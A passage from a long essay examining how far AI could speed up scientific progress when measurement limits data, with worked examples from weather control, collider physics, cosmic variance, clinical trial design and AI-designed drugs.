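Heninger concluded from pinball that someone who can't predict a system can't plan a strategy that works consistently. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, replied that the 12-bounce limit has almost no bearing on skill at pinball. He said professional players can keep a ball in play for days. As Heninger himself had explained, they do this by catching the ball on the flippers and sending it up ramps where its path is predictable. Gwern argued more broadly that an agent able to act on a system needs much less prediction. The chaotic plasma in a fusion reactor would escape within milliseconds, but fast controllers hold it in place with magnets, without forecasting it far ahead.

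In the pinball example, suppose a camera locates the ball to within a millimetre after every bounce, and a magnet can nudge it. One bounce increases the error to about five millimetres, which is much less than a disk's radius. The camera then measures the ball again, the magnet corrects its path, and the game can go on indefinitely. In principle, the controller needs only log2(5), or about 2.3 bits, of new information per bounce. Launching the ball with atomic precision supplies about 28 bits at once, enough for only 12 bounces. Control still depends on measurement, but many crude measurements can replace a single impossibly precise one. Heninger is right if the whole game must be predicted from the launch, but Gwern is right if the player can keep watching and intervening.

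Gwern argued that the same applies to weather, because the sensitivity that makes a system hard to predict also makes it easy to influence. If a butterfly can cause a hurricane by flapping its wings, another flap at the right place and time could prevent one. Vonich and Hakim's experiments offer some support for this, since changes no larger than the usual errors in a starting state changed the weather GraphCast simulated for weeks. But they found those changes by working backwards from a known outcome. A real controller would have to know beforehand whether a small change would prevent a hurricane or cause one, which nobody can predict beyond the forecast horizon.

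The controller would therefore have to steer repeatedly, looking only a few days ahead each time, and each push would have to move the weather by more than the forecast's own error. Large storms take days to develop, so the difficulty is the size of the pushes rather than their speed. Warming the lowest kilometre of air by one degree over an area of 1,000 by 1,000 km takes about 1.2 × 10^18 joules, roughly the world's electricity generation over four days. A superintelligence might need far less energy if it could find the places where small pushes grow fastest. Better observations would also help, since with a tenth of the error in the starting state, a push a tenth as strong could be enough.

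Between 1962 and 1983, the United States government ran Project Stormfury, in which aircraft dropped silver iodide into hurricanes to weaken them. Some of the hurricanes did weaken, but researchers later found that untreated hurricanes often went through the same changes, so they couldn't show that the silver iodide had any effect. Learning whether an intervention worked on a single storm requires a good forecast of what the storm would have done without it.

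Gwern also suggested a much less ambitious kind of control, changing taxes and insurance decades in advance so that fewer people build houses on exposed coasts. This requires knowing roughly how often hurricanes reach each coast, not predicting any particular one. More than a century of records gives a fair idea of that, though a warming climate makes the older records a less reliable guide.

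## Particle colliders and the one observable sky

Particle physicists have waited decades for some measurements, whereas a weather forecaster can get tomorrow's by waiting a day. Amodei used particle physics as his example of a field with too little data to choose between its theories. He was not sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator.

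Particle physics is a good example of a problem limited by measurement when the goal is to test theories of quantum gravity, which try to combine general relativity with quantum theory. Even a much bigger accelerator would hardly help. It is a weaker example for rare events that existing colliders already produce, because better analysis of the same collisions has improved results as much as years of extra running would have.

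### The Planck energy

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, sends protons round a 27 km ring and smashes them together. An upgraded version should reach 14 teraelectronvolts (TeV) per collision. One TeV is roughly the energy of a flying mosquito, which is a lot for something as small as a proton. Physicists expect gravity and quantum effects to become equally important near the Planck energy,

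√(ħ*c*⁵/*G*) ≈ 1.2 × 10^16 TeV,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, *c* the speed of light and *G* Newton's gravitational constant. This is about the energy in a tank of petrol, concentrated in a single particle. It is about 9 × 10^14 times the energy of an LHC collision, a gap of fifteen orders of magnitude.

A ring collider using the LHC's magnets would need a circumference of about 2,500 light years to reach the Planck energy. Experimental accelerators that push particles with waves in a plasma have added about 50 billion electronvolts per metre, over distances of about a metre. A straight machine that sustained this rate would still have to be about 26 light years long. A superintelligence might find a better method, but nobody knows of one that would bring such energies into a laboratory.

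At lower energies, any successful theory of quantum gravity has to agree with general relativity and ordinary quantum theory, because experiments have confirmed both. The best-known candidates are string theory, which replaces particles with tiny vibrating strings, and loop quantum gravity, in which space itself comes in discrete units. In the usual calculations, the effects of quantum gravity shrink with the square of the energy. At the LHC they would be of the order of

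(14 / 1.2 × 10^16)² ≈ 10^(−30).

A count of *N* random events varies by about √*N*, so detecting a change of one part in 10^30 would take about 10^60 collisions. About 2 × 10^17 will have occurred in each of the LHC's two largest detectors by the end of the upgraded programme. The data would be almost equally likely under rival theories that differ by this little, so no experiment of this kind could tell them apart.

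Some theories predict larger effects, and physicists have found clever ways to look for them. In one family of theories, light of higher energy travels slightly slower. A photon of 31 billion electronvolts might be slower by only a few parts in 10^18, but over seven billion years of travel it would fall about a second behind. In 2009 the Fermi space telescope recorded such a photon less than a second after the start of a distant stellar explosion, which counted strongly against the simplest of these theories. A superintelligence might think of many more such tests, but the Fermi result doesn't count against theories in which all light travels at the same speed.

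Existing data might also provide more evidence than they do now. General relativity explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that was already known. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of all known particles and forces except gravity, contains about two dozen constants whose values nobody can explain. Physicists have measured one of them, the strength of electromagnetism, to about one part in seven billion. A theory that predicted this number with nothing left to adjust would gain more than 30 bits of evidence, provided it had not been fitted to the known value. Arthur Eddington claimed to have derived from pure thought that the inverse of this constant was exactly 136, then changed his answer to 137 when better measurements came in, though the measured value is about 137.036.

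String theory is a hard case because it seems to allow a huge number of possible universes, commonly estimated at 10^500, each with its own constants. Picking out one of them takes about 1,660 bits of information, and the measured constants probably supply several hundred. Many wrong answers would then fit every measurement, just as many wrong keys fit a coded message shorter than its unicity distance. Better reasoning could still show, without an accelerator, that some of these universes are inconsistent, or that a rival theory is. How many candidates would survive is unknown.

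### Looking for pairs of Higgs bosons

In 2012 teams at the LHC's two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS, found the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the field that gives other particles their mass. Physicists still know little about how strongly Higgs bosons interact with each other. Measuring this might help explain why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter, and the direct way to do it is to look for collisions that produce two Higgs bosons at once.

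The Standard Model predicts one pair in about 2.4 trillion collisions. Each detector should therefore have seen about 4,600 pairs between 2015 and 2018. But Higgs bosons decay almost immediately, and most pairs leave behind the same particles as much commoner processes. Suppose a selection keeps 10 real pairs and 100 lookalikes. The number of lookalikes varies by chance by about √100 = 10, so an excess of 10 is only one standard deviation, or 1σ. With four times the data there would be 40 pairs among 400 lookalikes, whose number varies by 20, and the excess would be 2σ. In general,

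significance ≈ signal / √background, which grows as √(amount of data).

When random variation is the main source of error, a search's expected significance grows with the square root of the amount of data. Physicists usually claim a discovery at 5σ, so a search that expects 1σ needs 25 times as much data. An analysis method that multiplies the significance by *g* gives the same improvement as collecting *g*² times as much data.

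In *Study of Higgs boson pair production*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2025) looked for pairs of Higgs bosons in which one turns into two photons and the other into two bottom quarks. Only 0.26% of pairs decay this way, but ATLAS measures photons very precisely. A first selection kept 6,116 of all the collisions recorded between 2015 and 2024, and about five of those were expected to contain a real pair.

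ATLAS had already analysed the data up to 2018, and it improved that analysis in several ways. A bottom quark produces a jet, or spray of particles, and some of these particles start a few millimetres from the collision because the particle containing the quark travels that far before it decays. A new neural network, a transformer like those used in language models, is better at recognising these jets. Momentum sideways to the beam must balance, so ATLAS also used the photons' well-known momentum to correct the less precise energies of the jets. Together with a constraint from the known mass of the Higgs boson, this reduced the error in the total mass of the pair by 46%. Finally, ATLAS sorted the collisions more finely by how much they looked like real pairs.

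| Change | Rise in expected significance | Equivalent extra data |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network for bottom quarks | 20% | 44% |
| Momentum balance | 5% | 10% |
| Finer sorting | about 10% | about 21% |
| More collisions | 50% | 120% (actually collected) |

The first two improvements were equivalent to about 59% more data, since (1.20 × 1.05)² ≈ 1.59. All three together were equivalent to a little under twice the data, while the three extra years of collisions increased the actual amount by a factor of 2.2. The finer sorting was possible partly because ATLAS analysed the old and new collisions together, so that gain didn't come purely from reasoning. The neural network's gain did, because the network extracted information about bottom quarks from particle tracks that ATLAS had recorded years earlier.

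The search's expected significance was still only 1.0σ, and the observed significance was 0.8σ. *Combination of ATLAS and CMS searches for Higgs boson pair production* (ATLAS and CMS Collaborations, 2026) pooled five kinds of search on the 2015–2018 data and found 1.1σ, compared with an expected 1.3σ. The strength of the self-interaction could be anywhere from −0.71 to 6.1 times the predicted value, so these data can't rule out zero.

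Counting Higgs pairs also can't always determine the strength of the self-interaction. The two main ways to make a pair partly cancel, so the number of pairs falls to a minimum when the self-interaction is about 2.3 times its predicted strength and then rises again. Strengths of 1 and about 3.6 times the prediction therefore give roughly the same number. But the stronger interaction produces more pairs with a low combined energy, which the detectors record, so the two strengths can be told apart with enough pairs and a good enough analysis.

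### A threefold gain on paper

The upgraded LHC is due to start in 2030, according to *Combination of searches for nonresonant Higgs boson pair production in proton-proton collisions* (2025), and should eventually give each detector about 20 times as much data as it had by 2018. About five years before the latest forecast, physicists expected this to give a combined significance of 4σ. *Highlights of the HL-LHC physics projections by ATLAS and CMS* (2025) now gives 7.2σ for the same amount of data, or 7.6σ if the detectors also get 5% better at recognising bottom quarks and tau particles, which are heavy relatives of the electron. By the square-root rule, the step from 4σ to 7.2σ is worth

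(7.2 / 4)² ≈ 3.2 times the data.

With the older methods, the collider would have to run more than three times as long to reach the same significance. Two thirds of the planned data would now give 6.0σ, and the last third would raise the significance by 20%, close to the 22% that the square-root rule predicts.

The comparison is a forecast, and it doesn't isolate the effect of machine learning, because other parts of the analyses and their assumptions changed too. According to the projections, deep learning accounts for much of the progress, and *Higgs trilinear coupling in the standard model effective field theory* (2025) attributes the main improvements to better recognition of jets from bottom quarks. The 7.2σ figure also assumes that theorists will halve their uncertainties where this seems feasible. But the two collaborations call their scenarios conservative, because past analyses have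 improved by more than the added data alone would explain. The gain measured in the two-photon search is smaller, but it is firmer evidence and is in the same direction.

Nobody knows how much more information the recorded collisions contain, but most collisions are never recorded. Proton bunches cross inside ATLAS about 30 million times a second. Fast electronics select about 100,000 of these crossings, and software saves about 3,000 of those, so ATLAS permanently loses about 9,999 crossings in 10,000. No later analysis can recover a Higgs pair from a discarded crossing, but better selection at the time can save it. Selection limited the CMS search for pairs that decay into bottom quarks and tau particles until 2018, and CMS has since improved its selection enough to match ATLAS.

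The detectors also blur what they record. The true masses of Higgs bosons vary by only about 0.004 billion electronvolts, but the mass ATLAS calculates from two photons is off by more than one billion electronvolts. With a perfect detector, physicists could search for pairs in a window hundreds of times narrower, which would contain hundreds of times fewer lookalikes. Software can't undo all of this blurring, for the same reason it can't recover two overlapping stars from an old photograph, so removing the rest would require a better detector.

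In *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, Duraisamy (2025) disagrees with Amodei about where the difficulty lies. He thinks the main difficulty in high-energy physics is now managing complexity, and that people often cannot work through all the hypotheses even with the right raw data. This describes the Higgs search fairly well, though the search still needs more collisions. His view doesn't apply to quantum gravity, because the relevant data don't exist.

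### AI agents and old collisions

The neural networks in these searches do one task inside an analysis that people designed. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) gave the whole analysis to Claude Code. The agent got a short description of the goal, such as measuring how often a certain particle appears, and general instructions on how physicists in the field work. It had to choose which collisions to keep, estimate the background, work out the uncertainties and write the report.

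The team copied a safeguard from large collaborations, which hide the most important data until the method is final so that nobody can adjust it to get the answer they want. The agent developed its analysis on simulations and then tried it on a random 10% of the hidden data. Other AI agents reviewed each stage. One saw only the goal and the results, not the team's instructions, so that it would judge the work like an outside referee. The agent then needed a physicist's permission to analyse the rest.

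Moreno and colleagues ran this system on public data from CMS and from two detectors at LEP, CERN's previous collider, which closed in 2000. In one analysis it looked for Higgs bosons decaying into tau particles, a process physicists had already observed. In another it made the first Lund-plane measurement with LEP data. The Lund plane is a chart of the angles and momenta at which a quark gives off other particles after a collision. Physicists proposed measuring it in this form only in 2018, long after LEP had closed.

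This is good evidence that archives hold unused information, but weaker evidence that AI systems can extract it reliably. Moreno and colleagues closely checked only those two results, and they present the analyses mainly as a demonstration. They compare the reports to the work of a junior graduate student and warn that agents make subtle mistakes. They also cite Collider-Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce published LHC searches in simulation. No agent reliably beat an approach that involved a physicist.

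The agents save labour. A typical analysis takes a student or junior researcher years, and many possible measurements have never been worth that much time. But faster analysis does not reduce the random variation in the data, and it makes chance matches more common, as fast scripts can when people try to read Linear A. An excess of 3σ appears by chance about once in 740 searches, so agents that ran 10,000 independent searches would find about 13 by chance alone. Physicists would need new collisions to tell these from real effects.

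### Five numbers from one sky

The early universe was far hotter than anything a collider can produce, and some of its light still reaches us as the cosmic microwave background. This light set out about 380,000 years after the Big Bang from a sphere around us, and its temperature varies across the sky by about one part in 100,000. Adil, Koutras and Bunn (2024) point out in *Circumventing Cosmic Variance via Remote Quadrupole Measurements* that several theories of the early universe, including some that involve quantum gravity, differ from the standard one mainly in the largest patterns on this sky, which are also the patterns we can learn least from.

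Astronomers break the map into patterns labelled by a number *l*, the multipole, whose warm and cool patches are about 180/*l* degrees across. The pattern at each *l* consists of 2*l* + 1 separate numbers. According to the standard theory, random quantum fluctuations in the first moments of the universe set these numbers, so nobody could have calculated them in advance. A theory predicts only their average square, which physicists call the strength of the pattern. If each number follows a bell curve, its square typically misses the average by √2 times the average. Taking the mean of 2*l* + 1 squares reduces this error, and the uncertainty becomes

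√(2 / (2*l* + 1)) of the strength.

| Multipole *l* | Size of patches | Numbers available | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90° | 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 18° | 21 | 31% |
| 100 | 1.8° | 201 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.18° | 2,001 | 3% |

Cosmic variance is the uncertainty that comes from having only one sky to observe. It is like estimating how much people's heights vary from a sample of five people, where a more accurate tape measure doesn't help. A better telescope doesn't help either, because space missions have already measured the five numbers at *l* = 2 quite precisely. The limit hardly matters for small patches, because averaging 201 neighbouring multipoles around *l* = 1,000 reduces the uncertainty to about 0.2%.

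Having only one sky matters a great deal for the largest patches. The measured strength at *l* = 2 is about 236 in the usual units, while the standard theory predicts about 1,065. If that theory is right, about one sky in twenty should have a signal at least this weak. The five numbers measured at *l* = 2 are about 3.3 times more probable under a rival theory that predicts half the standard strength, which is less than two bits of evidence. Even that probably overstates the case, because astronomers noticed the weakness before they proposed explanations, and Adil and colleagues stress that any large set of data is bound to contain some unlikely things.

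### Seeing other skies

Collecting more evidence seems to require another sky. In *Getting Around Cosmic Variance*, Kamionkowski and Loeb (1997) noted that observers in distant parts of the universe would see light from different spheres, so their measurements would add to ours. We can't send people there to report back, but galaxy clusters can provide some of the same information. Electrons in a cluster's hot gas scatter some of the background light towards us. If the light reaching the cluster is brighter along one direction than across it, the scattered light becomes polarised, meaning its waves vibrate more in one direction than in another. Measuring this polarisation gives two of the five numbers that an observer in the cluster would find at *l* = 2.

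Each cluster has its own sphere, which is smaller than ours and touches it at one point. Many clusters would therefore let astronomers map the early universe throughout much of the volume inside our sphere, not only at its surface. By Kamionkowski and Loeb's rough estimate, for structures of size λ and a sphere of radius *R*, this could multiply the uncertainty by as little as

√(λ / *R*).

For structures a tenth as large as the radius, the uncertainty could fall to about a third. But the formula gives no improvement for structures as large as the radius, where cosmic variance is worst. *Analysis of the Kamionkowski-Loeb method of reducing cosmic variance with CMB polarization* points out that the original paper didn't calculate how similar the signals from different clusters would be, so it didn't show explicitly that a given set of clusters would reduce the variance.

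Adil and colleagues made a more detailed calculation for a model in which the largest fluctuations are weaker than in the standard theory. They asked how precisely different surveys could determine the size at which the weakening begins. About 100 clusters spread over a fifth of the sky, each with a signal three times the noise, would add roughly as much information on this question as a second, unrelated sky, cutting the uncertainty by about 30%. More than 10,000 clusters over the whole sky, measured with very little noise, would add about three skies' worth, enough to halve the uncertainty. These figures are the best any analysis could do, and real surveys may do worse.

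The measurement is also very difficult. Kamionkowski and Loeb put the polarisation at about one part in 100 million of the background's temperature, too weak for any instrument available in 1997 to detect. According to Adil and colleagues, CMB-S4, a proposed set of telescopes, would find about 100,000 clusters but could not measure each one's signal well. They estimate that a survey with similar equipment could reach the necessary sensitivity by spending several months of observing time on about 100 clusters. It would also have to separate the signal from other polarised light of similar strength, some of it caused by the clusters' own motion. Observing many more clusters at a similar distance would add little, because neighbouring clusters receive light from nearly the same sphere.

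## Testing new medicines

People differ from one another, and a treatment can take months or years to show its effects. Researchers measure those effects in clinical trials. In phase 1 they usually check a drug's safety in a few dozen volunteers. In phase 2 they look for signs that it works and for the right dose. In phase 3 they compare it with a placebo (a dummy treatment) or an existing drug in hundreds or thousands of people, choosing at random who gets which. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate that a cancer drug takes 10.8 years on average to go through the three phases and has less than a 5% chance of passing all of them.

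### Eleven months for one vaccine

Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, according to Gigafact. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 340 days later.

| Dates in 2020 | Days | What filled them |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January to 7 February | 25 | Making the first batch |
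| 7 to 24 February | 17 | Checking the batch |
| 24 February to 16 March | 21 | FDA clearance and preparations for phase 1 |
| 16 March to 27 July | 133 | Small trials of safety and dose |
| 27 July to 30 November | 126 | Phase 3, with 30,000 volunteers |
| 30 November to 18 December | 18 | The FDA's review |

The quick design relied on earlier measurements. Government scientists had already learned from other coronaviruses how to stabilise the spike protein that the vaccine teaches the body to recognise. Moderna had also enrolled more than 2,000 volunteers in nine trials of similar vaccines since 2015.

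Some of the waiting was biological. Volunteers in phase 3 had two injections 28 days apart, and researchers counted infections only from two weeks after the second, so no volunteer could contribute a result for the first six weeks. The FDA also wanted at least two months of safety records after the second injection for half of the volunteers. Recruitment took 87 days, ending on 22 October, but it overlapped with the waiting.

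The researchers then needed some volunteers to catch the virus. By the end of November, 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group had fallen ill, so the vaccine had prevented 1 − 11/185, or 94%, of cases. Far fewer cases were needed to tell whether the vaccine worked at all. If it were useless, each case would be equally likely to come from either group, while with a 94% effective vaccine about 94% of cases would come from the placebo group. Each case gives about 0.7 bits of evidence on average, so 15 cases are enough to favour the true explanation by a factor of about a thousand.

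The other cases made the estimate more precise, and the large number of volunteers helped show whether the vaccine was safe. Even so, a side effect that affects one person in 20,000 would have had an almost even chance of not appearing in any of the roughly 15,000 people who got the vaccine. Doctors recognised one rare side effect, heart inflammation in young men, only in 2021, after millions of people had been vaccinated.

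Administration took less time than it might have, because people did much of it in parallel. Researchers had a phase 1 plan by 14 February, according to the Division of Microbiology and Infectious Diseases' *mRNA-1273 Clinical Study Report 20-0003* (2024), ten days before Moderna shipped the batch. Large-scale manufacturing didn't delay the vaccine either. In testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2021), Moderna said it had started production before the FDA's decision and delivered 17.8 million doses by the end of 2020. The company started production without knowing whether the vaccine worked, so it risked having to throw the doses away.

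Amodei writes that regulators took nine months to approve the mRNA COVID vaccines and arguably should have taken about two. Nine months matches the time from the first human injection, in March 2020, to approval. The injections and the immune response take six weeks, so two months would have left about 18 days to wait for infections, check safety and review the results. Researchers would have had to either skip the small trials and run an enormous one or deliberately infect volunteers, and in either case accept much less evidence about safety.

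### Why trials need so many people

Suppose researchers give a drug to *n* patients and a placebo to another *n*, then score everyone's health. They measure differences in standard deviations, the usual unit for how much patients vary. Chance alone makes the gap between the two group averages vary by

√(2/*n*),

which is called its standard error. Researchers usually claim an effect only if the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because a useless drug would produce one that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time. They also want a good chance of noticing a drug that works. For an 80% chance (called 80% power), the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors above this threshold, or 2.80 in total. If the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, then

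0.2 = 2.80 × √(2/*n*), so *n* = 2 × (2.80 / 0.2)² ≈ 390.

The trial needs about 780 patients. Testing a drug with half the effect would take four times as many, while testing one with an effect of one standard deviation would take only 16 per group.

Better reasoning can reduce these numbers. An AI can use each patient's earlier records to predict how that patient would do without the drug, and researchers can then compare the groups by how far patients depart from their predictions. If the predictions correlate *r* with the outcomes, the variance falls to 1 − *r*² of the original, and the number of patients needed falls in proportion. With a correlation of 0.5, the trial needs 0.75 × 390, or about 290 patients per group. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency accepted a method of this kind. Cutting the number to a tenth would require a correlation of 0.95, which is unrealistic for most diseases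 because much of what happens to a patient depends on events after the trial begins.

Researchers could recruit even fewer patients by dropping the placebo group and comparing treated patients only with their predicted outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5, they would need about 150 patients in total instead of nearly 600. But if people who join trials get better care than those in the old records, they might do 0.1 standard deviations better than predicted even on a useless drug. That error is half the size of the effect the researchers are looking for, and recruiting more patients would not remove it. A placebo group would get the same better care, so the comparison would stay fair.

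Trials can shrink most when researchers know whom a drug helps. Suppose a drug has an effect of 0.8 standard deviations in a quarter of patients and none in the rest, for an average of 0.2 across all patients. If researchers can identify that quarter beforehand, they need only about 25 patients per group, though they may have to test about 200 people to find them. The breast cancer drug trastuzumab, for example, works mainly on the minority of tumours that make too much of a protein called HER2. An AI might spot such groups in old trial records, but somebody still has to measure each new patient's tumour.

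### Measuring something sooner

Researchers can also shorten a trial by replacing the outcome they care about with a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that is supposed to predict it. For example, they can measure blood pressure instead of counting strokes. In Moderna's trial, only about one in 80 people in the placebo group fell ill, so most volunteers gave little information about protection. But researchers can measure antibodies in every volunteer's blood within weeks.

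By 2022 the large trials had shown that people with more antibodies were better protected. On 30 June that year the FDA asked manufacturers to update their COVID-19 boosters for new variants, and on 31 August it authorised them. It relied on antibody measurements from people who had received a slightly different booster, and on tests in mice. Regulators therefore matched Amodei's figure of two months, but only because earlier trials had already linked antibody levels to protection.

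A surrogate measure can mislead when nobody has tested whether changing it helps patients. In the 1980s doctors knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them in the hope of saving lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested whether the drugs did so, enrolling only patients whose extra beats they had reduced. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

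The earlier records could not show whether the extra beats caused the deaths or a damaged heart caused both. As with walking and back pain, more records of the same kind could not have settled the question. Doctors knew that these drugs sometimes triggered dangerous heart rhythms, so a better reasoner might have been warier of them. It would still have needed the trial to learn that the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

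### AI-designed drugs in patients

The best-known drug of this kind is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within three or four years of diagnosis. Insilico's software suggested blocking a protein called TNIK, which nobody had linked to the disease, and designed a molecule to do it. Insilico took about 18 months to get from choosing the target to a candidate drug, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*.

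*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the phase 2a trial, in which 71 patients received the drug on one of three dosing schedules, or a placebo, for 12 weeks in groups of 17 or 18. The trial mainly tested safety, but it also measured how much air patients could blow out after a full breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the placebo group.

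The gap of about 119 ml is encouraging but uncertain. Based on the ranges Xu and colleagues give for each group, it is just under two standard errors, slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is also the best result from three schedules, and testing three made a large gap more likely to appear by chance. *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025) reports that only 12 of the 18 patients on the top dose finished the trial, compared with 88% of those on placebo. Some of those who stopped had liver problems. If the true effect were 119 ml, a trial would need about 40 patients per group to detect it reliably.

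Untreated patients with this disease lose very roughly 200 ml of lung capacity a year, or about 50 ml in 12 weeks. Individual patients' results in the trial varied by nearly 200 ml, so even a drug that stopped the decline completely would be hard to recognise in a trial that short. A longer trial gives the difference time to grow.

Insilico began phase 3 in September 2026. It plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, treat them for 52 weeks and compare how fast lung capacity declines in two groups of 160 (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The trial should be able to detect an effect about half as large as the one in phase 2a, if patients vary by a similar amount. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years under favourable conditions. Treatment takes only one of those years, and better organisation could probably shorten the rest, which includes recruitment and the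 regulator's review.

Insilico Medicine says in *AI Meets IPF* that it now takes 13 months on average to choose a candidate molecule, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years. That saves at most about three years. Insilico named rentosertib as a candidate in early 2021, so testing it will have taken about nine years if approval comes on schedule.

One drug has nothing like enough patients to show whether AI picks better candidates. The most cited figures come from Jayatunga and colleagues, who counted 75 drugs from AI companies that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives their results:

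| Phase | AI-derived drugs that succeeded | Usual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 40–65% |
| 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | about 40% |

If the true success rate in phase 1 were 65%, 21 or more successes out of 24 would happen only about once in 75 times, so luck probably doesn't explain the difference. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests that the software is good at designing safe, well-behaved molecules, which is mostly what phase 1 tests. But Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, point out that most AI programmes work on familiar targets and chemistry, where safety problems are rarer anyway. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients. We can conclude very little from the phase 2 figure, since 4 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%.

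Some drugs have also clearly failed. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Verge Genomics' drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, did not get beyond an early trial. Recursion Pharmaceuticals saw limited benefit from REC-994, its drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*.

Zasocitinib, a computer-designed psoriasis pill, has finished phase 3 trials. Takeda has submitted it to the FDA, which should decide in early 2027. Its original developer, Nimbus Therapeutics, designed it with software from Schrödinger that calculates how tightly molecules bind. Much of that software uses physics instead of learning from data, so whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug depends on the definition. Its target was also familiar, because another drug acting on the same protein had already reached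 patients.

### The compressed century

Amodei predicts that powerful AI could produce the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks a few discoveries, about one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. They are mostly tools for measuring or changing living things, such as gene editing and new kinds of microscope. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could have been made years earlier. Many also do not depend on one another, so millions of AI researchers could pursue them at once.

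He therefore expects these discoveries to come at least ten times faster. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and some facts cannot be deduced. He thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so it takes huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. For drugs that work very well, he expects a trial programme to take about a year.

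The sample-size formula supports part of this argument. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) reports that in two trials about 70% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. Eight patients per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. But Takeda tested the drug on nearly 3,000 people, some for more than a year, to compare it with an existing drug and to look for side effects, which can be rare or slow to appear even when a drug works well.

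Another objection is that researchers choose drugs using cells, animals and computer models that predict poorly what will happen in people. Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley argued in 2016 that the accuracy of these predictions matters more than how many candidates a company can screen. If a laboratory test correlates 0.3 with a drug's true benefit to patients, the best scorer out of 10,000 candidates will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations better than a typical candidate. If the test correlated 0.5, the best scorer out of only 100 would be about 1.3 standard deviations better. In this example, an AI that designs a hundred times as many molecules gains slightly less than one that raises the test's correlation from 0.3 to 0.5. Finding out whether a test is better requires results from patients.

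Some evidence about how changing a drug's target affects people already exists. People inherit different versions of the gene for the target, and which version a child gets from a parent is random, so comparing people with different versions is somewhat like running a randomized trial. Drugs whose targets are supported by such genetic evidence are roughly two to three times as likely to be approved. A better reasoner could learn more from these genetic records and from the data on failed trials that companies keep private. Amodei also expects AI to develop cell and animal tests that predict human results more accurately.

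In *Levers for Biological Progress*, the biology writer Niko McCarty replied to Amodei that many of biology's bottlenecks are biophysical, not computational. Nobody can even reliably predict whether a bacterium will make a working protein from a plant's gene without trying it in the laboratory. McCarty thinks biologists need faster experiments and better measurements before AI can simulate a cell. He does not discuss clinical trials, and an AI could help develop his remedies, such as faster-growing bacteria and cheaper DNA. His argument therefore applies mainly to an AI working with fixed evidence.

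### Drugs against ageing

McCarty also mentions that ageing happens over a lifetime, which makes it the hardest case for Amodei's forecast. Amodei thinks people might live to about 150, citing drugs that lengthen rats' lives by 25% to 50% and turtles that live for 200 years.

Suppose a drug halves the speed of ageing. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years, and with the drug it would double every sixteen. After one year the treated group's risk would be only 4% lower than the placebo group's, and after five years about 20% lower. To measure this, researchers have to wait for people to die. If *h* is the treated group's death rate divided by the placebo group's, the usual formula for 80% power is

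deaths needed ≈ 4 × (2.80)² / (ln *h*)².

For people in their early sixties, about 1% of whom die each year, *h* averages 0.89 over the first five years. A five-year trial therefore needs about 2,400 deaths, which requires about 40,000 people. Over ten years, *h* averages 0.79 and a trial needs only about 4,000 people. Researchers could finish the five-year trial within Amodei's window, but they would have no time to learn from it and try a second drug. Amodei concedes in a footnote that people might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years and not know it yet.

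Counting diseases as well as deaths would help. American researchers have planned a six-year trial of the diabetes drug metformin in 3,000 people aged 65 to 79, in which they would record new cases of several age-related diseases. For years they could not raise the money to start it.

Amodei guesses that the most important need is a reliable biomarker of ageing, a measurement that shows within months whether a drug is slowing the process. He adds that it must remain reliable when people design drugs to improve its reading. Researchers have built "ageing clocks", programs that estimate a person's biological age from molecules in the blood or chemical marks on DNA. Insilico Medicine reports that rentosertib lowered estimated biological age on six of them. If all six used samples from the same patients, their errors are probably not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it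 seems. The drug might also change the molecules that the clocks measure without slowing ageing, just as the heart drugs removed extra beats without preventing deaths.

Researchers could check the clocks without waiting decades. Some old trials of life-extending drugs, such as those that lower cholesterol, stored blood from patients whose later deaths are on record. If a clock slowed in the patients who took the drug, and slowed most in the trials where the drug saved the most lives, that would be real evidence for the clock. But a drug against ageing would probably work differently from a cholesterol drug, so the clock might not respond to both in the same way.

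## AI systems that run their own experiments

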